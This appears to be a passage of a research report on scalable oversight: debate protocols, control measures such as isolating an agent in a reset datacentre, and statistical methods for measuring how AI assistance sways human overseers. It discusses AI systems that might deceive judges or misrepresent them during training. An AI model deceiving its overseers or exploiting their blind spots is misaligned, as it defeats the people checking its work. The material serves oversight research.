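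Training can also make these mistakes more common. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when developers optimise AI systems for human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge who makes few mistakes on ordinary questions might therefore make many when judging a highly trained debater's arguments. The accompanying post, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warns that debate may also fail because nobody has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. Bowman's weighted vote had a simple version of this problem.

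Buhl and colleagues propose measuring systematic error with trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, though judges who do well there might do worse in other fields. Where nobody knows the answers, researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. They also don't know how much systematic error would be safe.

An AI model would simulate the human judges during training, which adds another source of error. Even if the people judged well, the model might imitate them badly or deliberately misrepresent them to help the system being trained.

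The sketch includes several ways to reduce the danger. Developers could give judges better tools or find out what number and type of judges works best. Debaters might block claims that people are likely to get wrong. The example also leaves out questions about values, because Buhl and colleagues expect people to be less biased about technical research.

As a last defence, Buhl and colleagues assume that some mistakes will get through. Since they can't tell where judges will fail or how serious the results will be, they treat every remaining error as maximally harmful. The agent therefore works in an isolated datacentre, which the company resets after each task, so that the agent would need many successful deceptions to do serious damage. They do not think current techniques are good enough to make the whole argument convincing.

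### Arguments that survive unknown mistakes

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, works out how blocking might operate when nobody knows where judges go wrong. The post assumes only that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, ε. If x is a question drawn from some collection μ, the assumption is

P(people are wrong about x) ≤ ε.

One AI debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute her. Some steps in the argument depend on a person's answer to a simpler question. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of all questions, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the person's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument survives every replacement Bob could make.

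This protects against mistakes that nobody has identified. People are wrong about at most a fraction ε of the questions, so one of Bob's options is to mark exactly those questions and correct every answer. An argument that survives all his options must survive that one too, so it would also convince a judge who made no mistakes.

Suppose Alice argues that a code change is safe, based only on a reviewer's opinion that one function can't affect permissions. Bob can mark that question and reverse the answer, so Alice loses even if the reviewer was right. To win, she needs other grounds that Bob can't also remove. The reviewer never has to say which of their opinions might be unreliable.

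The protection depends on which questions are in μ. Suppose people normally face 10,000 questions and get 100 wrong, so ε is 1%. Trained debaters could steer their arguments towards those 100 questions, and people might then be wrong almost every time they were asked. Irving therefore distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters put to them. Developers can observe the debaters' questions directly, but still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

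Bob's rule may also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, near the start of the debate. Cliff would decide whether to mark each question, and the developer would reset him after every answer so that he could not change his policy during the debate. The developer could also give Cliff a sample of questions from μ to check that he did not mark too many. But Cliff would have to work out a lot in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

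In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. Another objection in the comments is that Bob might be able to block too much by marking every question that bears on a claim, since these may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Alice would then lose even when she was right, and the protocol would be safe but of little use. This objection assumes that Bob chooses his rule after hearing the claim, as he does in the version with Cliff.

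Irving replied that developers could sometimes estimate ε by comparing people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams who had more time. Developers could also raise ε until the protocol stopped producing useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing", because ε would then depend on how much protection the protocol can provide while remaining useful, rather than on how often people are wrong.

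## How can oversight be measured without asking the overseer?

A tester can measure how AI assistance affects an overseer's judgement by giving her cases and comparing her verdicts with and without it. If the tester knows the correct verdicts, the comparison shows whether the assistance made her more accurate. If nobody knows them, the tester can vary the assistance at random and measure how much her verdicts change.

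### Cases with known answers

A known-answer item is a case whose correct verdict the tester knows and the overseer does not. For example, a software company could use old code changes, including some that later turned out to contain a serious fault.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 such items, each with two possible verdicts. An AI assistant gives the right verdict on 800 and the wrong one on the other 200. Working alone, the overseer is right on 70% of each group. With the assistant's help, she accepts 95% of its right verdicts and rejects 30% of its wrong ones.

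| Correct verdicts | Assistant right (800 items) | Assistant wrong (200 items) | All 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 560 (70%) | 140 (70%) | 700 (70%) |
| Assistant alone | 800 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 800 (80%) |
| Overseer with assistant | 760 (95%) | 60 (30%) | 820 (82%) |

Assistance raises the overseer's accuracy from 70% to 82%, but she would have scored 80% by accepting all of the assistant's answers unread. The share of the assistant's errors that she catches falls from 70% to 30%. A company that employs her mainly to catch those errors now has a weaker safeguard, and it could not tell this from her overall accuracy.

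The benefit also depends on how good the assistant is. If it is right on a share a of the items and the overseer's habits stay the same, her accuracy is

0.95a + 0.30(1 − a).

If the assistant is right only half the time, she is right 62.5% of the time with its help, which is worse than working alone. She does as well with it as without it when it is right about 62% of the time. Once it is right more than about 86% of the time, she would do better to accept everything it says. A company that tests her on easy cases, where the assistant rarely errs, could therefore misjudge how she will do on hard ones.

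The misleading items matter most, and there are usually few of them. With 200 misleading items, the tester can estimate the 30% catch rate to within about 6 percentage points. With 20, the margin is about 20 points. Even a perfect score is weak evidence if the test is short. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many clean results it takes to rule out a given failure rate. By this formula, an overseer who catches all of five planted errors could still be missing up to 45% of such errors, and she would have to catch 29 in a row to show that she misses fewer than 10%.

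Peh and colleagues are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI. Their evidence so far comes from simulated candidates, but it shows how a planted-error test can go wrong. When they told a current AI model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused, and its explanation sometimes revealed the planned error. They now use a program to insert errors into the model's draft after it replies. When they gave the model a faulty draft along with the source document, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. If overseers can give both documents to such an assistant, the test measures the assistant's ability to find errors rather than theirs.

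They also propose locking the finished work, switching the AI off and asking the person short questions about the work's contents. A tester could ask a code reviewer which of the nine files changed a permission check. Her answer would show whether she understood what she approved, though not what had influenced her. Peh and colleagues cite a study of programming students in which about a third struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

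### Better judgement or more trust?

An overseer's accuracy can rise because she tells right answers from wrong ones more easily, or because she accepts more answers from an assistant that is usually right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs.

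Call it a hit when the overseer rejects a wrong answer and a false alarm when she rejects a right one. Her sensitivity, d′, measures how well she tells them apart, and her criterion, c, measures how reluctant she is to reject anything:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.52 and 5% becomes about −1.64. When the overseer works alone, she counts as rejecting an answer if her verdict differs from the one the assistant would have given.

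| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Overseer with assistant | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |

She became much more willing to accept the assistant's answers (a shift in her criterion) but hardly better at telling which were right (her sensitivity). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models acting as overseers, points out that higher sensitivity and a shifted criterion have opposite implications for design, and that one cannot tell them apart from a single accuracy score.

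Accepting more answers may have been reasonable, because an overseer who knows that the assistant is right four times in five has good reason to trust it. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, the overseer should reject an answer only when what she sees is at least four times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. Her actual threshold is about 3.4, so she is close to the best she can do. With her original sensitivity of 1.05 and the ideal threshold, she would score about 81.7%, so almost all of her 12-point gain comes from relying on the assistant's record.

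Now suppose that missing an error is four times as bad as rejecting a sound answer, a cautious assumption for safety work. The ideal threshold falls to 1, which corresponds to a criterion of 0, the same criterion she used before she had any help. Whether the assistance harmed her judgement therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and a tester has to decide that before interpreting the scores.

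A tester also has to count false alarms. Peh and colleagues note that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. They recommend including true but surprising statements alongside the planted errors. They also correct scores on short tests, because a hit rate of 100% has an infinite z-score. The correction adds half a hit and one item, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

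These calculations assume that the evidence from right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. They also don't identify the cause of poor sensitivity. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer can notice a problem only if she has the relevant information, can pick it out and understands it correctly. A reviewer would get the same score whether she missed a weakened permission check because the summary omitted it, because she skimmed past it or because she did not see why it mattered.

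### Confidence scored against the truth

Known answers also allow a tester to score confidence. An overseer is well calibrated if she is right on about 80% of the verdicts that she gives with 80% confidence, and likewise at other levels. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. If p is her stated probability that a verdict is correct, and o is 1 when it is correct and 0 when it is not, her score is

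average of (p − o)².

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

In the worked example, the overseer accepts 900 answers, of which 760 are right, and rejects 100, of which 60 are wrong. She would be perfectly calibrated if she reported about 84% confidence whenever she accepted an answer and 60% whenever she rejected one. Her Brier score would then be 0.14, which is better than the 0.25 she would get by reporting 50% every time. But on the 200 misleading items, she would accept 140 wrong answers with 84% confidence and score 0.55, which is worse than if she had reported 50% for each.

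An overseer can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be confidently wrong whenever the assistant misleads her. A tester should score the misleading items separately, although the overseer can't do this in real work because she doesn't know which items are misleading. Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. If the assistant's accuracy falls and she keeps reporting 84% confidence, she will become overconfident.

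### What testing costs

A tester can only use cases for which someone can establish the correct verdict. Experts can do this for old cases in which a fault eventually appeared, or for questions within their own field. Scalable oversight is meant for cases that experts cannot settle, so the test cases will tend to be easier than those, or at least different.

Experts in some fields disagree about what a correct verdict is. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy at once. They expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between simple checklists and experiments with real overseers. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on AI. An auditor can use a checklist to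 confirm that overseers were told about this tendency. Finding out whether they catch errors takes test cases and people trained in experimental methods, and the work may have to be repeated whenever the AI system or the staff change.

Peh and colleagues found that such tests can be sensitive to small changes. On one task, they added six facts that filled gaps in the background material but did not affect what the person had to do. The share of runs in which the model left in a particular fault fell from nine in ten to four in ten. A set of misleading items built around one version of an assistant may therefore no longer mislead anyone after an update.

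### Withholding the assistance

When nobody knows the right answers, a tester can flip a coin for each case to decide whether the overseer sees the assistance. Because chance decides which cases get assistance, the two groups should otherwise be alike. The average verdict with assistance minus the average without it therefore estimates the assistance's average influence on verdicts. Ben-Michael and colleagues used this design in their trial at bail hearings.

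Measuring an AI system's influence requires a comparison with unassisted decisions, because agreement with the system is not evidence of influence. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The system may have had no influence if officers would have reached the same assessments in 95% of cases without it, but if they would have agreed with it in only 60%, it changed at least 35% of their assessments.

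EDPS also describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. The researchers, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gave AI recommendations to only some of the participants. They used two AI systems, only one of which they had designed to reduce bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. If the researchers had used only the fair system, they might have mistaken participants' willingness to follow it for a preference for fairness.

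If the help is good, withholding it will lead to worse verdicts in some cases. Comparing assisted with unassisted cases can also understate the assistant's influence, because a reviewer who has seen the assistant classify a certain kind of function as harmless may later apply that opinion to an unassisted case.

### Changing which side the assistant takes

A tester can instead give everyone assistance and randomly choose which verdict it favours. The flip rate is then the gap between how often people choose an option when the assistant favours it and how often they choose it when the assistant favours the alternative. It was 72 points in the Anthropic trial of data analysts. A flip rate of 0 means that which option the assistant favoured made no difference on average, and 100 points means everyone followed the assistant. The method needs no correct answer, so a tester can use it on matters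 of judgement such as whether a risk is acceptable.

The flip rate can also be measured on known-answer items. If the assistant's errors in the worked example had fallen on a random 200 items, the overseer would have chosen the correct verdict 95% of the time when the assistant favoured it and 30% when it did not. Her flip rate would be 65 points on questions where one side is wrong. The same rate would be less worrying if she were choosing between two equally good methods, because following the assistant would do no harm.

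The flip rate compares one kind of assistance with another, not with what overseers would decide unassisted. Suppose 50% of overseers would approve a change by themselves, 80% approve when the assistant argues for it, and 45% approve when it argues against. The flip rate is 35 points, but 30 of those points come from the argument for approval. Adding a third group without assistance would reveal this, but would require a larger experiment.

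A low flip rate can also hide an influence that both versions of the assistant share. If both direct the reviewer to the same two files, she may miss a fault in another file whichever side the assistant takes. Withholding assistance better measures an assistant's everyday effect, because a flip rate measures what the assistant can do when a tester has told it to take a side.

### How many judgements are enough?

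Suppose 50 overseers each judge one case with the assistant favouring approval, and another 50 judge it with the assistant favouring rejection. If p₁ and p₂ are the true approval rates in the two groups, and each group contains n judgements, the 95% margin of error on the flip rate is about

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

If both rates are near 50% and n = 50, the square root is 0.1 and the margin is about 20 percentage points. A measured flip rate of 15 points would then be compatible with any effect from zero to 35 points.

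| Judgements in each group | Margin of error on the flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points either way |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 800 | 5 points |
| 5,000 | 2 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many judgements. The margin shrinks somewhat when approval rates are very high or very low, as they are when the assistant persuades nearly everyone, so a small trial can establish a very large effect, but it often misses a moderate one. If the true flip rate were 20 points, a trial with 50 judgements in each group would fail to detect it nearly half the time. Detecting it four times in five would take almost 100 in each group. A result of "no significant effect" from the smaller trial is therefore only weak evidence that the assistant isn't changing judgements.

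Collecting several judgements from each person gives less information than collecting the same number from different people. Suppose each group has five people who judge ten cases each, and each person's assistant keeps the same lean throughout. If judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, those 50 judgements carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 33 points. Varying the lean from case to case for each person avoids much of this loss, but makes it more likely that someone will notice the lean changing.

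### Recording an answer before the advice

An overseer can also give an answer before she sees the assistance and another afterwards. EDPS suggests this for decisions that are not urgent, as a way to detect automation bias (accepting a machine's output too readily). For numerical judgements, researchers usually report the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer).

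If a reviewer first puts the chance of a serious fault at 30%, the assistant's estimate is 10%, and she settles on 15%, she has moved three-quarters of the way to the assistant's estimate. The weight is therefore (15 − 30)/(10 − 30) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the assistant's estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

This is the easiest of the measures to use, because it needs no control group and can be calculated for individual cases. But it can mislead when the advice is close to the first answer. If the advice had been 28% and the reviewer had ended at 25%, her weight would be 2.5, although she moved only five points. If the advice matches her first answer exactly, the formula divides by zero and gives no figure, even though the agreement may have made her much more confident.

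A tester also has to compare the weight a reviewer gives the assistant's advice with the weight she should give it. If she and the assistant are equally accurate and err independently, the ideal weight is 0.5, and it is higher if the assistant is more accurate. A tester who knows the correct answers can also compare the weight she gives to good advice with the weight she gives to bad advice. If the two weights are equal, she is not telling good advice from bad.

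Some of the change between an overseer's first and second answers may not come from the advice. People often change their minds when they look at a case twice, so a tester should ask some overseers for a second answer without showing them anything new. Giving a first answer may also change how overseers use the advice. According to EDPS, radiology departments sometimes ask for an initial reading because it may reduce automation bias. If it does, the measured weight given to the advice will be lower than in ordinary work, where nobody records a first answer.

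### Detecting slow change

Months of working with an assistant may change how an overseer judges even when it is switched off, as Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces suggests. To detect this, a tester can slip the same items into an overseer's work several months apart, without assistance each time, and do the same with a group who never use the assistant. The change that assistance caused is then

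(later − earlier verdicts of the assisted group) − (later − earlier verdicts of the unassisted group).

For example, if approval of the repeated items rises from 60% to 72% among assisted overseers and from 60% to 65% among unassisted overseers, the assistant accounts for 7 of the 12 percentage points. The other 5 might come from new company rules or growing familiarity with the code.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, show why such a comparison needs many people and items. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in their own fields from 0 to 10, then to rate seven in a second round. In each round, six ideas came from an AI system and one was written by people. The human-written idea was the same both times, and participants did not know it would be repeated. The median gap between rounds was 23 days, so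 the study does not show how ratings change over months.

The researchers' two ratings of the repeated idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual ratings varied so much that a person's score would have to change by more than 4.4 points out of 10 to show with confidence that her opinion had changed. On average, the repeated idea gained 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that expert ratings are inconsistent, but only weak evidence that they drift in one direction. They also found no clear change in how much weight people gave to criteria such as originality and clarity.

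Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted their AI system to match the first set of ratings. Its new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. They then subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea, which turned the gain into a loss of 0.16 points. They conclude that the improvement was illusory. But the confidence interval for the corrected figure is −0.77 to 0.45, so an improvement of 0.29 remains possible. Subtracting one noisy rating from another gives a noisier result, and they agree that several repeated ideas per person would have been better.

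Everyone in the study saw AI-generated ideas, so it cannot show whether those ideas changed anyone's standards. Testing that would have required a group who rated only human ideas. Such a group is hard to maintain in a workplace, because unassisted overseers will work more slowly, may miss faults that the assistant would have found, and will probably hear about its output from colleagues. Overseers may also recognise items they have rated before, especially memorable ones.

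The unassisted group's results can also show whether overseers are losing skill. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. Suppose the overseer in the worked example loses practice and her unaided accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, while her aided accuracy stays at 82%. The measured benefit of assistance rises from 12 points to 22, although nothing has improved. A company that tracked only the gap between assisted and unassisted work would think the tool was becoming more valuable.

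### Hidden tests at airports and in hospitals

Many airports already test baggage screeners during their normal work. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. It then displays the bag again without the added picture, so the test does not let a real threat through.

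In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the tests were hard enough that screeners failed at least a tenth of them. This is acceptable for a first impression, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the result has consequences for the screener. By the standard formula relating reliability to test length, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests per screener, and reaching 0.9 about 390.

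Testing with planted threats is practical for airport screeners because they see so many bags. The airport added fictional threats to 2.9% of images, so a screener would encounter 100 of them in about 3,400 bags. If a company planted faults in code changes at the same rate, a programmer who reviewed ten changes a day would need well over a year to encounter 100. The company could plant more faults, but they would take up more of her time and would no longer be rare.

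Buser and colleagues also checked the results against nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners' scores on the fictional items predicted how well they did on the real ones, which is the strongest evidence that seeded tests measure something useful. Another team had earlier found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in a second.

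Unrealistic items remain a problem. In research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the composite images looked artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that this could undermine the method, because a screener may learn to spot the editing instead of the weapon. Similarly, an unusual style or a date that doesn't fit could reveal that a code fault was planted. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of items that represent what screeners are supposed to find.

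The tests also change the behaviour they measure. People are worse at finding things that rarely occur, and airports add fictional threats partly to make threats less rare. Screeners also know that the system is monitoring them, and some airports reward or penalise them for their scores. They may therefore search better than they would without the tests. An employer who keeps testing also keeps this benefit, but if the tests stop after a month, the scores may no longer apply.

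The airport system recorded hits and misses but not false alarms, so its data can't be used to calculate sensitivity. The X-ray machines also had no automated explosive detection, so the scores measure vigilance rather than the effect of a machine's advice. To measure that effect in AI oversight, a tester has to put errors in the AI's advice.

Medical researchers have measured how AI advice affects judgement, though in experiments and not during routine work. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications that they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly in those cases, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.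 Both experiments detected the influence without asking participants whether they had felt it, but people may be less careful with test cases than with real patients.

### When overseers make the same mistakes

Agreement between overseers is easy to measure without known answers, but it is informative only if they make different mistakes. EDPS suggests having two people judge critical cases, either one after the other, with the second reviewing the first's decision, or separately, without knowing each other's verdict. Even if they work separately, both may be repeating the same assistant's opinion.

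A tester can measure how far two overseers' mistakes overlap by giving both of them items with known answers and counting how often they miss the same error. Suppose each overseer misses 70% of the assistant's errors. If they miss them independently, both will miss the same error 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, and together they will catch 51%. If they fall for the same arguments every time, together they will catch 30%, and the second overseer will have added nothing. The closer the share of errors that both miss is to 70%, the more their mistakes overlap.

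This method misses mistakes shared by the people who wrote the answer key. If a whole profession overlooks a kind of fault, work with that fault will be marked as sound, and an overseer who spots it will be scored as raising a false alarm. Items based on faults that later caused real failures reduce this problem, because the failure showed that the fault was real. But such items are scarce, and they leave out any fault that has not yet done damage.

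### Leans that overseers don't know about

To measure a flip rate, a tester has to hide from overseers that the assistant's opinion was chosen at random. On live cases, this could harm people who never agreed to take part. For example, a doctor might follow a randomly chosen recommendation when the other option was better for the patient. Testers can avoid this by using closed cases. On live cases, they can reduce the risk by restricting the assistant's leans to options that competent people would defend, and by correcting any seeded error before a verdict takes effect, as the airport system does.

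The overseers' interests also matter. Those who discover that a tool argued for randomly chosen positions may distrust it afterwards, even when it is right. Telling them at the end may also fail to undo the tool's effect on their judgement, since disclosure did not reverse the shift in opinions in the autocomplete experiments. An employer could instead ask for consent in advance, explaining that some recommendations will be random but not which ones. This would make people more suspicious than usual and probably lower the flip rate somewhat, but that is a reasonable trade-off for not deceiving staff about their own tools.

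### Scoring what overseers say

Once a tester has measured how much an assistant influences overseers, she can use the measurement to score their own reports of that influence, provided she asks for them in the same units. If she measured a flip rate, she could ask, "In how many of 100 cases like these would your verdict have changed if the assistant had argued for the other side?"

Reports can be wrong in two ways that call for different treatment, as these invented figures for two teams show.

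| Overseer | Reported changes per 100 cases | Measured flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1, first overseer | 10 | 50 |
| Team 1, second overseer | 30 | 30 |
| Team 1, third overseer | 50 | 10 |
| Team 2, first overseer | 10 | 40 |
| Team 2, second overseer | 20 | 50 |
| Team 2, third overseer | 30 | 60 |

Team 1's reports of the assistant's influence are exactly right on average, but the person who feels least influenced is the most influenced. Everyone in Team 2 underestimates the influence by 30 points, so their reports still rank them correctly. A manager could correct Team 2's reports by adding 30 to each, but could use only the average of Team 1's.

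Measuring an individual overseer's flip rate precisely takes a lot of data. With 50 judgements for each lean, the rate is uncertain by up to 20 points either way, which could easily put the members of a team in the wrong order. Noise also weakens the observed correlation between overseers' reports and their measured flip rates. If the true correlation is 0.6, and the reliabilities of the reports and the flip rates are 0.7 and 0.5, the tester should expect to observe about 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.35. She might then wrongly conclude that overseers know little about themselves, because noise in her measurements has lowered the correlation.

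Worthless reports of influence can look perfect if a tester pools everyone's judgements and compares the cases where people said the assistant had influenced them with the cases where they said it had not. Suppose people sometimes say "it influenced me" when their verdict matches the assistant's, and never say it otherwise. Every judgement in the "influenced" group then matches the assistant's, so the flip rate in that group is 100 points, even if people were only noticing that they agreed with it. A tester can prevent this by asking overseers to estimate the assistant's influence before they see which side it takes, or by comparing each person's reports on half of her cases with her flip rate on the other half.

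If overseers recorded an answer before seeing the AI's advice, a tester can check individual cases by hiding that answer and asking the overseer to recall it. An overseer whose estimate moved from 30% to 15%, but who remembers starting at 20%, has reported 5 points of movement, a third of the actual 15. This tests her memory, not her ability to estimate an unaided verdict she never reached.

Finally, the tester needs to know whether overseers' reports add anything to what she could have guessed. Zhang and colleagues multiplied each researcher's stated weights by that person's ratings on eight criteria, and the total strongly predicted the overall rating. They took this as a sign that people's stated standards matched their judgements, but someone who rates an idea highly on every criterion will probably rate it highly overall, whatever weights she states. A fairer test would replace each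 researcher's weights with a colleague's and see whether the prediction got worse. Reports of the assistant's influence can be checked in the same way. If a colleague who knows only the assistant's record and the type of case can predict an overseer's flip rate as well as the overseer can, the employer doesn't need to ask the overseer.

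## Can overseers learn to notice the influence?

Training could improve an overseer's judgement, so that she rejects more of an AI assistant's mistakes without rejecting more of its sound advice. It could also help her say more accurately how much the assistant influenced her. Either improvement can happen without the other. For example, a rule that she must read every changed file before opening the summary may prevent a mistake without teaching her anything about how the assistant influences her, and an overseer who learns that confident summaries usually persuade her may still be persuaded by them.

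### Teaching people about introspection

Pronin and Kugler (2007) tried to use a short lesson to remove the bias blind spot, which is people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. *The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) describes the experiment. One group of students read an article, supposedly from *Science*, about classic experiments in which people did not know what had influenced them. A control group read an unrelated scientific article. Then, in what they thought was a separate study, all the students compared their own susceptibility to various biases with that of their classmates. The control group rated themselves as less susceptible than their classmates, but the students who had read about introspection did not.

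Reading about a particular bias did not have this effect. In earlier studies that Bownds (2009) summarises in *Our bias blind spot*, people who had just shown a bias read a description of it and still denied having shown it. Pronin suggests that warnings fail when people understand a bias but expect to feel it working, whereas her lesson taught participants that they would not feel it.

Pronin doesn't report testing whether the students' judgements became less biased. Their self-assessments improved only in a limited sense, because a group with no blind spot can still contain many people who are wrong about themselves. For example, a student who is unusually easy to sway is mistaken if she now rates herself as average. An overseer taught the same lesson might accept that an assistant can sway her as easily as it sways her colleagues, but she still wouldn't know which of her verdicts it had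 changed.

### Guided interviews

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tested whether a skilled interviewer could help people notice swapped choices. They repeated the choice blindness experiment with 30 management and engineering students, who each chose the more attractive of two faces 15 times. The experimenter swapped three of the chosen photographs. After two of these swaps, participants looked at the swapped photograph and explained their choice as usual.

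The remaining swap came first for some participants and second or third for others. In this swap, the experimenter returned the photograph face down and interviewed the participant for 17 to 45 minutes. He asked her to go back in her mind to the moment she first saw the two faces, then asked what she had looked at first, what happened next and how she knew she had decided. He never asked "why", because the researchers think that question invites people to justify themselves. The participant turned the photograph over only at the end.

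| Response to the swap | After an interview (25 swaps) | Without an interview (48 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed on seeing the photograph | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Clearly identified the photograph at the end of the experiment | 9 (36%) | 4 (8%) |
| Gave weaker signs of having noticed | 3 (12%) | 7 (15%) |
| Did not notice | 5 (20%) | 32 (67%) |

The interviews raised total detection from 33% to 80%, but even after an interview, participants immediately objected to only about a third of swaps. Most of the other detections came at the end, when the experimenter either asked whether anything had seemed odd or revealed the trick.

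Petitmengin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the interviewer's repeated requests to recall the photographs and the moment of choice. The order of events may also have helped. In the usual experiment, people explain their choice while looking at the wrong face, whereas these participants described their chosen face from memory before seeing the wrong one. Someone who has just spent half an hour describing a blonde woman can compare that fresh description with the photograph of a dark-haired one.

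The interviewer also knew which photographs had been swapped. The researchers argue that he could not have given the answer away, because he never suggested what the faces looked like, and they recorded the interviews so that this could be checked. But half an hour of questions about one photograph may make participants suspect that it is special. Warning people to expect swaps is much quicker and may also help, although Vogel found that choice blindness persists even when people know to look for them.

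Petitmengin and colleagues go further and conclude that the participants' descriptions of how they chose were reliable. Response times give this some support. Participants who said they had decided immediately took 1.2 seconds on average, and those who described having trouble took 4.5. But a person can remember a face, and how quickly she chose it, without knowing what made her prefer it. The researchers suggest comparing the descriptions with eye-movement recordings, which would at least show whether people looked where they said they had.

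The interviews came after the choices, so they could not have improved the choices. In AI oversight, a similar interview might help a reviewer remember that she was worried about a permission check before she read the summary. She still would not know what she would have found in the files she never opened. Such interviews would take half an hour or more per verdict, so a company could use them only for a few important decisions.

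### Reports made during the task

Thinking aloud avoids some problems of memory, but people may still not mention a bias. Pronin describes an experiment in which 27 people learned that they had done badly on a supposed test of social intelligence. They then thought aloud about whether the test was valid, and only three showed any awareness that they might be biased. In a similar experiment, 32 people thought aloud while comparing their own traits with the average person's, and only one showed such awareness.

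Some of the people who did badly on the test may still have judged it fairly, and so had no bias to notice. But the harshest critics rated themselves as hardly more biased than those who praised the test (a correlation of 0.17, too small to distinguish from chance). Observers saw more bias in the harsher critics (a correlation of 0.48).

Asking people for reasons can also change their judgement. In a 1993 experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, which Pronin also describes, students chose a poster to take home. Those who had to think about their reasons before choosing were less happy with their posters than those who had not. Judging whether a program is safe is less a matter of taste, and a reviewer who has to explain the verdict may well look at the program more carefully. Either way, an employer should not assume that asking reviewers for reasons will leave their verdicts unchanged.

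A colleague can still use a spoken or written record to see how the assistant affected a review, even if the reviewer never says it influenced her. For example, the reviewer might say, "the summary covers this, so I'll skip the other files".

### Answering before the AI does

Teachers sometimes mark papers without seeing the names, and orchestras hold auditions behind a screen. Pronin suggests they may do this because they know they would not notice a bias if they had one. An employer can likewise hide the assistant's verdict until the overseer has recorded her own.

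This is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Ji (2026) writes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that such designs aim to reduce over-reliance by prompting people to reflect on AI recommendations. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several such designs with ordinary AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chose the design its overseers preferred could therefore pick the least protective one.

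More recent experiments suggest that answering before seeing the AI's answer gives only partial protection. In a 2025 study by Recchia and colleagues, participants estimated a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, but researching the question afterwards still made them more confident in its mistakes. In Anthropic's 2026 trial, the agent's preference had an effect of 53 points on data analysts who had already stated their own, compared with 72 points across all decisions. Committing to an answer may explain the difference, but analysts who spoke first may also have had firmer opinions. Neither study randomly assigned people to answer first, so neither can show how much doing so helps.

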